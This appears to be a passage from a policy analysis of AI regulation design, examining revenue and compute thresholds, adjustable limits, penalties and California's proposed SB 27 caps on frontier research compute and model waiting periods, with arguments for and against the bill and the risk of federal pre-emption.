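Limiting a rule to the largest developers gives fewer companies a reason to oppose it. In 2025 a committee of the California Assembly added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law sets the threshold at $500 million. A threshold reduces opposition only if start-ups believe the rule won't hurt them, and many didn't believe that about SB 1047.

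Brookings mentions critics who fear that such thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A developer just below the line has a motive to stay there. Technical progress causes a larger problem, because it reduces the computing power needed to reach a given ability. If that amount fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 10²⁵ in just over two years, and a law with a 10²⁶ threshold would not cover the new model.

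SB 53 tries to address this with a yearly review. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. But the department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays the same unless legislators change it. A 2024 committee version of SB 1047 would have let an agency update the definition on its own from 2027.

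### Limits an agency can adjust

Legislators can set a range and let an agency choose a figure within it. This lets them pass a bill without agreeing on the exact figure, and the agency can respond faster than legislators could. Developers may still oppose the bill because they can't predict what the agency will do.

The loosest limit the law allows determines how much of the benefit remains if the industry captures the agency. Suppose developers use two thirds of their computing power to make models more capable, and a law lets the agency cap that share at anywhere from 10% to 30%. Even with a 30% cap, developers would have to cut the computing power they use for this work by more than half. Without the upper bound, the agency could set the cap at 70%, which is more than developers already use and so would not require any cut.

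The law should also cover what happens if the agency does nothing. If the agency is too understaffed to act, companies will have an outdated rule if the old limit stays in force, or no rule if the limit expires without renewal.

### Larger penalties and one-way reviews

A fine larger than the gain from cheating is one of the few ways to lower the chance of hollowing out without raising the cost of honest compliance (C), provided developers can tell what the rule requires. If the rule is vague, an honest mistake could cost billions, and developers would have good reason to fight the bill.

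Daily fines suit duties that delay a developer, because the gain from cheating also grows daily. By skipping its sixty-day test, Larkfield would gain about $3.3 million a day in sales. Its better chance of winning the $50 billion prize would be worth another $28 million a day, but a regulator would struggle to prove that figure in court. A fine based on a percentage of revenue is easier to calculate, but it is too small for a young company with a powerful model and few customers.

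Some laws make standards harder to weaken than to strengthen. Federal law bars the Department of Energy from loosening its efficiency standards for household appliances. In 2020 the department avoided this restriction by creating a separate class, with no efficiency limit, for dishwashers that finish within an hour. It reversed the decision in 2022.

An ordinary legislature can't stop a later one from repealing its laws, but voters can sometimes protect a law they approve from repeal. In 2020, California voters approved a privacy law that the legislature can amend by a simple majority only if the change furthers the law's purpose. Any other change has to go back to the voters.

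In the earlier example, a rule whose risk of being hollowed out was 0.2 a year had a 37% chance of being intact after five years. If a one-way review halved that risk, the chance would rise to 61%. After one year it would rise only from 82% to 90%, so this design helps much more if the danger is distant. It can also backfire when the original rule is badly designed, because if nobody can formally relax an unworkable safeguard, the people who carry it out will probably relax it informally.

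### What SB 27 would require

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in the California legislature on 7 December 2026. The bill's most important figures are still blank, and amendments may change any of the terms below.

In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the bill's two main limits. They work for the AI Futures Project, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027.

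One limit caps the share of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier AI research and development. This includes training models, running experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer an example of how a cap could change a company's use of computing:

| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
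|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research that doesn't raise capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, most of the computing power that the cap frees goes to customers, who pay for it. If a developer has enough demand, a cap could therefore cost it less in the short run than a delayed release does. In the longer run, the developer falls behind any rival that the rule doesn't cover.

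The other limit is a waiting period, whose length is also left blank. After a developer last changes a frontier model's weights, it may continue training and testing the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. Until the period ends, it may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models.

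The waiting period matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a new model takes twelve months to develop its successor, and the law adds a four-month wait. The cycle gets a third longer. If a fully automated lab could develop the successor in two months, the same wait would make the cycle three times as long. (This ignores the work a lab could do with older models while it waits.)

Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on what their models can do and how they divide their computing power. The reports would include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, but only from October 2028.

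From July 2027, California's emergency office, Cal OES, could slow AI progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of computing go to safety. Focal News reports that the office would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Before taking such steps, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

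The limits cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, counting computing and pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Becker said these are the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. A court could order a company to comply and fine it for each violation and each day. The maximum fine would be $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. If exceeding the cap earned Larkfield as much per day as skipping its test, a daily fine of 0.16% of its $20 billion revenue would cancel the gain. If the state caught only one breach in four, the fine would have to be about 0.63%. If legislators leave the percentage at or near zero, SB 27 will have the same problem as SB 53.

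### Which hedges does it contain?

| Design | In SB 27 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Cheap floor with a costly layer | Partly. SB 53 is already the floor, but the cap and waiting period start on a fixed date instead of a trigger |
| Waiting for rivals | No. The limits apply whatever developers outside the bill's reach do |
| Only the largest developers | Yes, with a higher threshold than SB 53's |
| Adjustable limits | Yes, every quarter |
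| Penalties that exceed the gain | Possibly, depending on the blank percentage |
| Weakening harder than strengthening | No. The agency needs findings to add restrictions |

The lack of a trigger is deliberate, and there is a good argument for it. If AI could begin to improve itself within months, a trigger might fire too late, and developers would have a strong incentive to deny that it had fired.

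Keeping SB 53 as a separate floor is the most valuable hedge. If SB 27 fails, SB 53 remains in force, and legislators can still pass AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and add embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz says another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. These stricter proposals could make SB 27 look like the compromise.

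### The case for the bill

White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker argues a race between developers is "eclipsing safety checks". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside him, said companies skip even basic safety practices: "Nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind." The economic models of competition support this part of the argument, that racing weakens safety checks.

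Lifland and colleagues hope the bill could provide "quite optimistically, a year or so" for safety research and for a national or international agreement. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI self-improvement) by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would need to use the year to adopt more durable measures.

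Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he wouldn't have a year ago, because he would have worried that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking because he thinks self-improving AI may be close. In the model's terms, his estimate of B went up and he accepted the same h.

Some staff at the companies the bill would restrain also support it, though their employers may well disagree. Mowshowitz lists two OpenAI employees in favour and one Google DeepMind researcher who hopes Google will back it.

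### The case against it

SB 27 is only days old, so the best guide to the companies' objections is what they said about SB 1047 in 2024. Local News Matters quotes Google's warning that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI development and deployment. Meta said it would deter innovation. SB 27 would restrict research much more directly than SB 1047, so the companies could oppose it more strongly.

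Opponents could fairly add that a rule binding only some developers helps the others. If SB 27 delays Larkfield by a year, a foreign rival six months behind could take the lead. Supporters can answer that the delay is still valuable, but whether it is depends on how careful the new leader is.

Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, supports parts of the bill but worries about a cap on the share of computing used for research. One drawback is that the amount allowed rises with a company's total computing power. If Larkfield's total doubles every year, then after about 21 months a 20% cap will allow it as much research computing as it uses now without a cap. Cal OES could lower the cap to compensate, but would need findings each time. The cap also favours companies with many customers, because they can do more research while staying under it.

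Critics often say that AI safety laws protect the largest companies from competition. Mowshowitz thinks this criticism makes little sense for this bill, since its limits apply only to those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. He seems right that the bill wouldn't protect them from start-ups, but it could favour the leading lab with the most paying customers over the others.

### What counts as research?

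Much AI work makes a model both safer and more useful. InstructGPT's alignment training, for instance, led human raters to prefer its answers to those of a much larger model. Dean and Larsen would count any work that raises capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the line is hard to draw and that companies could misclassify work without meaning to deceive anyone. If staff at Larkfield know the company is close to its cap, they will tend to describe borderline projects as safety work.

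Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of, say, 30 projects that a company has classified as not raising capabilities. An auditor would pick the projects at random, giving those that use more computing a proportionally higher chance of selection. If mislabelled projects made up a tenth of Larkfield's computing in this category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

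Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing operations. Suppose half of Larkfield's useful work runs on chips that register twice as many operations as its other chips do for the same work. If Larkfield does all its research on the other chips, research that takes up 30% of its useful computing will be reported as 20%, which would satisfy a 20% cap.

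Lifland and colleagues are most concerned about the bill's exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, which they want legislators to remove or revise. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below this line may be better than the older, larger models that companies could use under the waiting period. A lab could then automate its research with the small model and never wait. If companies could also avoid the cap by working only with small models, the bill would lose much of its effect even if every company complied with it.

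### Moving the work elsewhere

OpenAI claimed that companies would leave California if SB 1047 passed (Fortune, 2024). The bill was vetoed, so the claim was never tested. SB 53 is a weak test of it because complying costs too little to make moving worthwhile.

Frontier developers already run many of their largest data centres in other states, so SB 27 can work only if the cap counts a company's computing everywhere. Moving a data centre then wouldn't help, and Larkfield might have to give up its Californian staff and customers to escape the law. That would be a serious loss for a company based in California, though perhaps not for one with few ties to the state. Opponents would probably also argue in court that California can't regulate research done in Texas.

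A company may not need to move. Lifland and colleagues note that a start-up could use Larkfield's newest model for AI research without waiting or adding to Larkfield's share. Larkfield could then buy the results, or the start-up. Legislators could close part of this gap by counting research that a developer commissions or acquires.

### Can the state keep up?

SB 27 would start limiting research eighteen months before the reports had to be independently verified, and Cal OES could not audit companies in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues consider this too weak and too slow. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so verification could start after the period the bill is mainly meant to cover.

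The gap affects the waiting period as well as the cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on research needs verified reports on computing use, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors. Without such reports, the state would have to rely on whistleblowers and on executives' fear of signing a false statement. That fear offers some protection, and Dean and Larsen expect that boards would check the numbers carefully for their own sake if misreporting carried real liability.

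Verification can be fairly good once it starts. Dean and Larsen think an ordinary audit wouldn't be robust enough for an enforced slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Becker says the cost of the evaluators is still undecided.

Cal OES would have to make difficult technical decisions every quarter about a few very well-funded companies. Larkfield could respond to each proposed restriction with a long list of less burdensome options and sue if the agency failed to consider them. Attorney General Rob Bonta appears willing to enforce AI rules. He sponsors the bill and sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. But only his office could bring cases, and a later attorney general may have other priorities.

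The April start date is ambitious. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect nine months too late. To meet the date, legislators would normally have to pass SB 27 as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, will decide whether to sign or veto it.

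### The federal draft

Congress could override SB 27 even if California passes it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create a new federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state laws on AI model development. Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft and that it could conflict with some of California's proposals.

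SB 27's cap and waiting period clearly regulate model development, so if Congress passed the draft unchanged in mid-2027, California couldn't enforce them until mid-2030. The draft might also block much of SB 53, in which case California would lose both the costly layer and the floor. Any value in the federal framework would partly offset that loss.

A strict state bill could make federal pre-emption more likely, because the companies it covers would lobby harder for pre-emption. Suppose pursuing SB 27 raises the chance of pre-emption from 20% to 40%, the bill has a 30% chance of passing, and the floor and the costly layer have invented values of 16.3 and 35. The expected value is about 13.0 from the floor alone if SB 27 is not pursued, and about 16.1 from the floor and the costly layer together if it is. Pursuing the bill remains worthwhile unless it raises the chance of pre-emption above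 about 51%.

Congress may also set its own costly duties. In November, another bipartisan group of representatives published an outline for a safety law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A federal cap would bind developers in every state and remove the reason to leave California. But Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass one.
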